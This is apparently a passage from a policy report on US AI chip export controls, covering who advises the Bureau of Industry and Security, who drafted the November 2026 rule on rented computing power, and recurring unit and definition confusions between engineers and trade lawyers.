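Suppose an official drafting the October 2022 rule had asked Nvidia's engineers whether a limit of 600 GB/s on communication between chips would keep chips like the A100 out of China. The engineers would have known that Nvidia could slow the link on an existing chip within weeks, and that the modified chip would train models almost as fast. Saying so could have lost their employer a large market. They could have protected that market without lying by answering a narrower question than the one the official had in mind.

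There is no public information on whether officials consulted companies, but they have good reasons to. Only a chip company knows in detail what it will sell in two years, and a limit written without that knowledge may be obsolete when it takes effect. Companies also have to apply the rule, so they notice when a definition can be read in two ways.

By law, committee members serve in a "representative capacity", which means that they speak for their industry and aren't covered by the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees. An official can protect against bias by asking for measurements rather than recommendations, putting the same question to competitors, or having someone else test the product, as BIS now does for the H200.

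Companies may also be franker in private. Nvidia's representatives reportedly told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could track chips, though its trade association publicly doubted this. Such frankness is probably the best argument for closed sessions, but closed sessions also prevent outsiders from finding out when a company has told officials one thing and the public another.

Industry groups complained that officials had left them out of work on the diffusion framework. The National Foreign Trade Council's *Leading Industry Associations Call on Administration to Cease Publication* objected to late rules that officials had written "absent industry consultation". Export Compliance Daily reported that John Neuffer, who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, said the restrictions lacked "any meaningful input from industry". Nvidia's Ned Finkle attacked the framework as a "200+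 page regulatory morass", but Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the published version had 168 pages, which suggests that he had not seen the final text. Companies tend to find consultation inadequate when they dislike the result, so these complaints don't show how much BIS had consulted them.

The largest companies have other ways to reach officials. Jensen Huang lobbied the president directly for H200 sales, a kind of access no committee of engineers has. Nvidia is also becoming a source of enforcement information. It will learn things about its customers that BIS can't easily learn by itself, through its location software and the expanded export-control programme described in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026).

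### Institutes and market analysts

RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Institute for Progress (IFP) don't sell chips, and they publish their reasoning. Outsiders can check that reasoning, unlike what a committee member says in a closed session. For example, anyone with the H20's datasheet can repeat the calculation behind the warnings about its memory bandwidth.

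The institutes can usually say precisely what a chip with published specifications will do, but they have to guess how many there are, who has them and which chips will come next. IFP had to judge Nvidia's B30A from expected specifications, which Nvidia could still have changed. CNAS's estimate of chip smuggling had a very wide range, partly because its researchers had no access to Nvidia's sales records or the government's export data.

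Commercial analysts fill part of this gap. SemiAnalysis talks to suppliers and buyers throughout the industry, and it gave the first warning about the H20. But its customers, who include investors and technology companies, pay for information that others lack, so it can't publish all its evidence. Outsiders therefore can't check an estimate that relies on its private data, such as its total for restricted chips in China.

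### Who pays for the research

Much of the money for independent research on AI chips comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has made grants to RAND, CNAS, IAPS and IFP. In 2019 it provided $55 million to start Georgetown's CSET, which published the early reports on AI chips. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

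Politico reported in 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, around the time its researchers were helping the White House with the executive order on AI. Critics quoted in the coverage thought donors worried about distant catastrophes were drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. An official who reads reports from four institutes may also think they reached the same conclusion independently, even if the same donor funds them all.

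Another objection is that Anthropic, which supports strict chip controls, could benefit if they hold back Chinese competitors. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and later took a job there.

The institutes reply that their donors don't decide what they conclude. RAND has long had its own system of review and has worked for administrations of both parties. Moskovitz has said he moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit. Defenders can also point out that Nvidia has far more money at stake in these rules than any institute. Researchers at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy have disagreed in print, for example about whether to count fine-tuning towards a compute threshold.

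That disagreement is about how to design a threshold, though, and few of these researchers question whether governments should restrict compute at all. The donor is more likely to influence which subjects get researchers than to cause a report to include a false number. An official can safely use an institute's figure for the H20's memory bandwidth, whoever paid for the report. The recommendation to ban the chip deserves more caution, because it depends on judgements about China and risk that the donor and the researchers may share.

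### Expertise inside the government

BIS is small for what it regulates. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) describes it as a 500-person agency responsible for everything from commercial aircraft to semiconductors. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million, which senators said was 10.5 per cent of BIS's total budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. That implies a budget of about $190 million. The charge Nvidia took that spring for its unsold H20s was more than 20 times as large.

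The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and an experienced chip architect can earn several times that in industry. BIS therefore depends heavily on people who have stayed for decades, many of whom have now left. Timura and Toussaint write that senior career officials left or were encouraged to leave in 2025, and that licence processing times reached their highest level in more than 30 years.

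They also noticed fewer new rules, and a preference for shorter, less technical ones. As lawyers for exporters, they saw an opportunity, because newer officials might be more open to industry's ideas for simplifying the rules. Such openness has been hard to find. In November 2026, *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) still described a department that stressed enforcement and engaged less with companies. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* quotes former officials who describe "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Secretary Howard Lutnick. Former employees may have grievances, but the licensing delays suggest the trouble was real.

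Some of the government's best hardware experts work outside BIS. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review licence applications before BIS decides them. Defense employs engineers for this work in its Technology Security Administration, and Energy can ask its national laboratories, which run some of the fastest supercomputers in the world. The laboratories' staff know what a large computer contributes to weapons design. The laboratories don't sell chips, though they buy from companies that do. Their advice on particular applications almost never becomes public, because the Export Control Reform Act protects licensing information.

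### From research into office

Some researchers have influenced the rules by joining the government. Saif Khan, who has degrees in physics and law, wrote CSET's 2019 paper on keeping America's lead in AI chips and, with Alexander Mann, its 2020 guide to the chips. In the Biden administration he worked on technology policy at the National Security Council and advised the Commerce Secretary. He later joined IFP, which opposed selling the H20 and H200 to China.

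In early 2023, a few months after the first American controls, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of chip-making equipment. The sequence fits Khan's 2019 proposal, but other officials could have had the same idea because they could also see who made the machines, and no public document shows what he contributed.

Lennart Heim trained as a computer engineer and stayed outside government. He worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and then at RAND, and he advised the European Commission as an outside expert. Heim is German, and BIS requires its committee members to be US citizens, so he presumably would not have qualified for ISTAC. He could still publish, brief officials and appear on podcasts, and his arguments are much easier to trace than Khan's because he made so many of them in public.

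Career moves can create conflicts of interest too. Tarun Chhabra went from CSET to the National Security Council, where he coordinated technology policy, and then joined Anthropic in 2025. An official who expects to work for an AI company or a trade law firm has some reason to stay on good terms with it. But a ban on such moves would shrink an already small group of people who understand both chips and export law.

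### Tracing a provision to an adviser

Advice that came before a rule didn't necessarily shape it, since officials may have had the same idea or heard it from somebody else. The strongest evidence of influence is a statement by the agency. The chip limits provide one good example, because BIS said that it had worked closely with ISTAC on the wording of the TPP definition. Even in that case, the members' names and drafts are not public.

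There is less evidence that officials get hardware expertise from outside analysts. SemiAnalysis's warning about the H20 came 17 months before BIS limited memory bandwidth in its letter to Nvidia, but the criteria that became public came with no explanation of their origin. Officials in the Biden administration had also wanted to act against the H20, so BIS could have decided on the limit without reading SemiAnalysis.

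Ideas have also passed from officials to outside researchers. RAND, for example, developed BIS's idea of chips that communicate quickly only with a fixed set of other chips. Someone who compared only the RAND report with a later rule would probably credit the idea to RAND by mistake.

Public comments are the easiest channel to study. For the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks commenters to put their names on the files and publishes everything they don't mark as confidential. Researchers can compare those comments with the final rule, if the bureau issues one. They can also request ISTAC's records under the Freedom of Information Act, though officials can withhold trade secrets and internal deliberations. The emerging technology committee is exempt from the usual duty to make its records available, so if it has taken over ISTAC's work on chips, that work will be harder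 to trace.

### Who wrote the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules and circulates them to other departments. On 15 November 2026, it announced that its rule on rented computing power had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan.

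Other agencies have often had a large influence on export-control rules. Officials from four departments worked on the 2006 formula for computer performance, and National Security Council staff helped shape the 2022 chip controls. BIS much less often credits other agencies with writing a rule. The Export Control Reform Act gives the Commerce Secretary the power to issue these rules, so BIS had to publish the text whoever wrote it. Treasury does not usually help review export licences.

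BIS didn't explain the arrangement, but the timing offers a possible reason. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible chip diversion. Former officials were accusing the Commerce Department of ignoring evidence of smuggling, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight. The White House may have wanted someone other than Commerce to draft the rule. BIS may also have wanted people to know that it hadn't made the choices itself.

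Treasury had some relevant experience. Since January 2025 it has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies, using training-compute thresholds and ownership tests. The November rule also depends heavily on ownership. But it uses BIS's TPP as its unit of measurement, and its foundry changes revise a BIS rule from January 2025, so the drafters must at least have worked from BIS's texts. BIS had also been studying remote access since the summer. The rule lists Patrick McCartney, the head of BIS's computing division, as the contact for technical questions, but this doesn't show whether he helped write it.

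Nobody has said publicly who chose the limit of 12 million, and nobody has publicly credited an advisory committee, a national laboratory or an outside institute with any part of the rule. The drafters of the diffusion framework had evidently calculated its company allocations in H100s, but the new limit isn't a whole multiple of the score of an A100, an H100 or a B200. It equals the combined score of exactly 200 GB300s, but that may be a coincidence because 12 million is a round number.

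Treasury has to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, but it can withhold drafts and internal advice. The National Security Council doesn't, because a federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the Act does not cover it. Its papers are presidential records, which the public can begin to request five years after a president leaves office. For this administration, that means January 2034 at the earliest.

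## Recurring misunderstandings between engineers and trade lawyers

Engineers and trade lawyers have published very little about their conversations over these rules, so the evidence of their misunderstandings comes mostly from regulations, official corrections, law-firm notes and research papers. These documents can show that an error remained at publication, but they seldom show who made it or whether anybody objected.

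*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 policy documents and found no clear, consistent definition of either "AI model" or "AI system", although the EU AI Act gives different duties to the providers of each. An earlier study it cites found that AI researchers define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers compare it with human thinking. Compute rules raise similar problems with even plainer words, including "operation", "chip" and "know".

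### Amounts and speeds

The common abbreviations make FLOP and FLOP/s hard to tell apart, because "FLOPs" is usually the plural of FLOP, while "FLOPS", with a capital S, usually means FLOP/s. Chip makers advertise speeds, so a lawyer who has mostly read about chips can easily assume that FLOP includes "per second".

In July 2025, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, described training compute as the "cumulative number of floating point operations per second" used to train a model. "Per second" contradicts "cumulative", because training compute is a total number of operations, not a speed. The Commission's text uses FLOP for the total and FLOP/second for the speed of a chip.

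Specialists also confuse total operations with operations per second. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), who work on AI risk at the University of California, Berkeley, write that compute thresholds are "often measured with floating-point operations per second". Their next sentence lists thresholds of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, which are all totals. They held two workshops with outside experts while preparing the paper.

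Both documents give the right numbers, so copying them is harmless, but calculating with the wrong unit can cause large errors. If the 10^25 threshold were a speed in operations per second, reaching it would take about ten billion H100s, and no developer would ever have to notify the Commission. The 2023 executive order's cluster threshold of 10^20 is a speed. Someone who mistook it for a total number of operations would think that a single H100 reached it after 28 hours.

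A lawyer may ask only how fast a client's cluster is. But under the AI Act, whether the client must notify the Commission also depends on how long the training run lasts and how much fine-tuning follows, so the client could miss its two-week deadline.

The Commission's hardware formula offers a simple way to check the unit. It multiplies a chip's speed in operations per second by its running time in seconds, so the result is a number of operations. Drafters can avoid confusing the total with the rate by writing "total number of operations" or "operations per second" in full.

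### Operations of different sizes

To an engineer, a number of operations means little without the size of the numbers involved. American and European officials have dealt with this in opposite ways. BIS multiplies speed by bit length to get TPP, while the European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The last column below assumes that 2,000 H100s train a model for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed:

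| Precision | H100 speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP of one H100 | Operations under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 990 | 15,840 | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

The TPP barely changes, but only the 8-bit run crosses the European threshold of 10^25 operations. A company that tracks its clusters by TPP for export controls could wrongly conclude that number format makes no legal difference in Europe either.

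Each method suits its purpose. An exporter knows which chip it is selling but not how the buyer will use it, so BIS needs one score per chip that applies whichever number format the buyer uses.

The Commission is measuring the work that went into a particular model. DeepSeek reported that training with 8-bit numbers kept its models' prediction error within 0.25 per cent of the error with 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit operation therefore contributed about as much as a 16-bit one, so counting it as half would have understated the training. Counting them equally also fits the Commission's other formula, 6 × P × D, which doesn't include bit length. This approach may work less well if developers start training mainly with 4-bit numbers and each operation contributes noticeably less.

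The American order and the AI Act also differ on integer operations. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the order, which counted "integer or floating-point operations", and the Act, which mentions only floating-point ones. Companies often run finished models with 8-bit integers to save memory, and they may do so when one model writes private training data for another. Read literally, the Act leaves those operations out. The Commission's guidelines call for counting all operations equally, which suggests that the Commission would include them, but the guidelines can't change the Act. Adding "integer or" to the Act would settle the matter.

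### One chip or two

Nvidia's B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. A 10,000 GB/s link connects them, and software treats the pair as a single processor. Engineers may use "chip" for either the die or the package, and Nvidia has changed which one it counts. In March 2025, Jensen Huang said the company would start counting dies, so a planned rack with 72 packages became the "NVL144". Nvidia later went back to using 72 in the name.

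The choice decides whether the B200 is within the January 2026 limits for China:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 die | 18,000 | 4,000 |
| One B200 package | 36,000 | 8,000 |
| *Limit for case-by-case review* | *21,000* | *6,500* |

The Bureau of Industry and Security adds up the performance of all the processing units on an "integrated circuit", or IC, and everyone seems to apply this to the whole package. But the notes to its January rule exclude from interconnect bandwidth any traffic "to other ICs on the same package", so an IC there must be smaller than the package. A lawyer for a chip maker could use this to argue that a B200 is two integrated circuits, each within the limits.

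The argument would probably fail, because the *Definitions of Terms* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) includes a "multichip integrated circuit". But BIS could rule the argument out by using "die" for a piece of silicon and "package" for the product that contains it. Performance density doesn't have this problem, because it is the same for the die and the package.

The Commission's hardware formula works with dies or packages, as long as the developer uses the same unit for the count and the speed. If an engineer reports 4,000 dies and a lawyer looks up the speed of the two-die package, the estimate will be twice as high as it should be.

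### One cluster or several

An engineer usually calls a group of chips a cluster if they can work on one job together, which depends mainly on the network. A regulator also needs to know who is responsible for the chips and where they are. These definitions combine the two concerns differently:

| Rule | What counts together | Threshold | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAR definition of a "supercomputer" (2022) | A system within 41,600 cubic feet | 10^17 FLOP/s at 64 bits, or twice that at 32 bits | About 1,500 |
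| Executive order (2023) | Machines in one data centre with links over 100 Gbit/s | 10^20 operations per second | 25,300 to 101,000 |
| BIS reporting proposal (2024) | Machines with links over 300 Gbit/s, at any number of sites | 10^20 operations per second | 50,500 to 101,000 |
| Rule on rented computing power (2026) | One data centre or several "linked" ones | TPP of 12 million for Chinese customers | 757 |
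| EU AI Act | All the computation used to train a model, wherever it takes place | 10^25 FLOP in total | Depends on time |

AI engineers find the supercomputer definition the strangest. An inspector can measure 41,600 cubic feet, which is room for about 400 racks, but putting chips in a smaller room doesn't make a model train faster. Scientists use 64-bit numbers for work such as simulating weapons, while AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer.

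The choice of precision matters for the H20, which the Institute for Progress argued Tencent had used in a supercomputer. At 64 bits, an H20 performs about one trillion operations a second, so a system would need 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. At 32 bits, it performs 44 trillion, and about 4,500 are enough. An official who checked only the 64-bit figure would miss almost every H20 cluster.

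The 2023 order used an engineering idea when it described machines as "transitively connected". If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster. A lawyer who didn't know the term might look for a direct cable between A and C.

As Morrison Foerster describe it, the November 2026 rule's test for linked data centres sets no minimum network speed. A minimum would suit a rule about training, but an operator could avoid it by slowing the link and still let the same Chinese customer run finished models at every site. If BIS wants to limit how much computing power one customer can get, it could count all the computing power that customer rents from an operator, regardless of the network.

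### What counts as knowing

Engineers tend to say they know something once they have measured it. The "knowledge" that triggers the November 2026 rule is broader. The definition quoted by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) includes "an awareness of a high probability", which officials can infer if someone consciously disregarded facts they knew.

The EAR definition sets no threshold for the probability. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 customers, ten of which are secretly Chinese-owned. Its screening software catches nine of the ten but also flags 5 per cent of the others, or about 50 customers. A flagged customer has only a 15 per cent chance of being Chinese-owned (9 ÷ 59).

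An engineer could reasonably say that a flag doesn't mean the company knows anything. A lawyer might agree that 15 per cent is not a high probability and still insist on following up every flag. If the company ignores a flag and the customer turns out to be Chinese-owned, officials can treat that decision as evidence that the company knew. BIS has long advised exporters not to "self-blind", or cut off information that would normally reach them.

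The company can also calculate that its screening has missed about one Chinese-owned customer. An engineer may write in a report that the company knows this. The estimate is much weaker evidence in law, because the licence requirement depends on what the company knows about a particular transaction, and each of the 941 unflagged customers has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being Chinese-owned.

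The Bureau of Industry and Security requires sellers, foreign foundries and data-centre operators to investigate their customers, but they don't all have the same information. A seller may never learn who rents chips from its buyer, while the operator has contracts, payments and usage logs. The operator's engineers may therefore hold the most important evidence without realising it. If they stop keeping certain logs to save storage, an investigator might later suspect that the company was trying not to learn what its customers were doing.

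In 2004, BIS proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not", but kept the old wording. The change would have given engineers a threshold of 50 per cent, but exporters could have been liable on weaker evidence. The proposal also included a safe harbour, a set of steps that would have protected exporters who followed them.

Engineers can build a fixed duty into software more easily than one that depends on judgment. An example of a fixed duty is the identity check for all foreign customers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Officials could combine the two by listing minimum checks for every customer and requiring further investigation when a check raises a concern.

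The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets no sample size or confidence level for the laboratory test of chips going to China. If 59 randomly chosen chips all pass, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of a large batch would fail. The exporter still has to certify that the description is accurate, with no margin of error. BIS could state how many chips a laboratory must test and how many failures it will accept.

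### Fixed numbers and changing technology

A lawyer who advises on a chip that will go on sale in two years wants a limit that will still apply then. An engineer who suggests a limit often means it as an estimate for current technology. They can agree on 10^26 operations in a meeting without noticing that only the engineer expects the number to change.

California's legislators tried two ways of setting a compute threshold in SB 1047, which was vetoed. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a draft of May 2024 covered any model trained with enough computing power that its developer could expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This threshold would have fallen as methods improved, but developers would have had to predict benchmark results before training. The final bill instead used a fixed number of operations, which a state agency was to update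 from January 2027.

A March 2024 draft AI law by a group of Chinese scholars covers models that reach "a certain level" in compute, parameters or scale of use, without specifying a number. A regulator could adapt this easily, but a company couldn't plan around it until the regulator chose a figure.

A fixed compute threshold gives developers a target to stay below. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a technique called model expansion, in which a developer trains a small model, enlarges it and continues training. They estimate that this saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. At the upper end, a model that would normally take 2 × 10^25 operations would take 4.8 × 10^24, less than half the European threshold. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom they quote, warns that developers have an incentive to get under a threshold without making their models less dangerous.

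The European Commission allows exceptions in both directions to its 10^23 figure for general-purpose models. For example, a model below the figure can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. Companies can plan around the figure, but a lawyer and an engineer still need to review unusual cases together.

Rules can also specify who may change a number, how much notice companies will get and what happens to projects already under way. For models already in training when the duties began in August 2025, the Commission asked developers who expected difficulties to explain how and when they would comply. A chip maker with a processor halfway through design would benefit from similar treatment in export rules.

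### How drafters fix these problems

The simplest fix is to put a technical definition in the rule and reuse it. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines total processing performance (TPP) in a technical note to 3A090, and it referred to that note for its new limit in January 2026. Reuse can also spread mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that most official definitions of AI systems and models go back to the OECD, whose later revisions made the ambiguity worse. They propose a conceptual definition to explain what a thing is and an operational one that officials can apply.

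Worked examples let lawyers check that they have understood a formula. One of the European Commission's eight examples is a model that used 370,000 hours of H100 time. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation, the Commission gets 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The calculation uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, so a lawyer can see that the higher sparse figure on Nvidia's datasheet is the wrong one. But the Commission doesn't mention that 989 is the 16-bit speed, so a developer that trains at 8 bits and copies it will report half the correct total.

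BIS also posted a worked example of how chips would count against the diffusion framework's limits. Such examples can expose bad drafting as well. In the 2022 chip rule, BIS's example of a chip exactly at the limit contradicted a literal reading of its own definition.

After a rule is published, official answers to questions about it help if they come soon enough. Crowell & Moring describe guidance on Chinese companies' foreign offices that came more than a year after BIS caused confusion about them.

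Comment periods let outsiders report problems, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often opens them only when it publishes a rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) submitted its comments on the diffusion framework on 15 April 2025, three months after publication and four weeks before the Commerce Department abandoned enforcement. BIS sometimes has to correct a rule that companies are already following. It published the revised chip limits in October 2023, and in April 2024 it issued "Corrections and Clarifications", which amended twelve parts of the EAR.

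Shared drafting can catch errors before they have legal effect, as when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and its technical advisory committee rewrote the definition of total processing performance (TPP). Whether it does depends on who takes part. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule, which doesn't show whether any engineer read the test for linked data centres.

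A simple test would be to give an engineer and a lawyer the same draft rule and datasheet and ask each to classify the chip independently. If they had classified an A100 under the 2022 rule, their scores might have differed by a factor of two.
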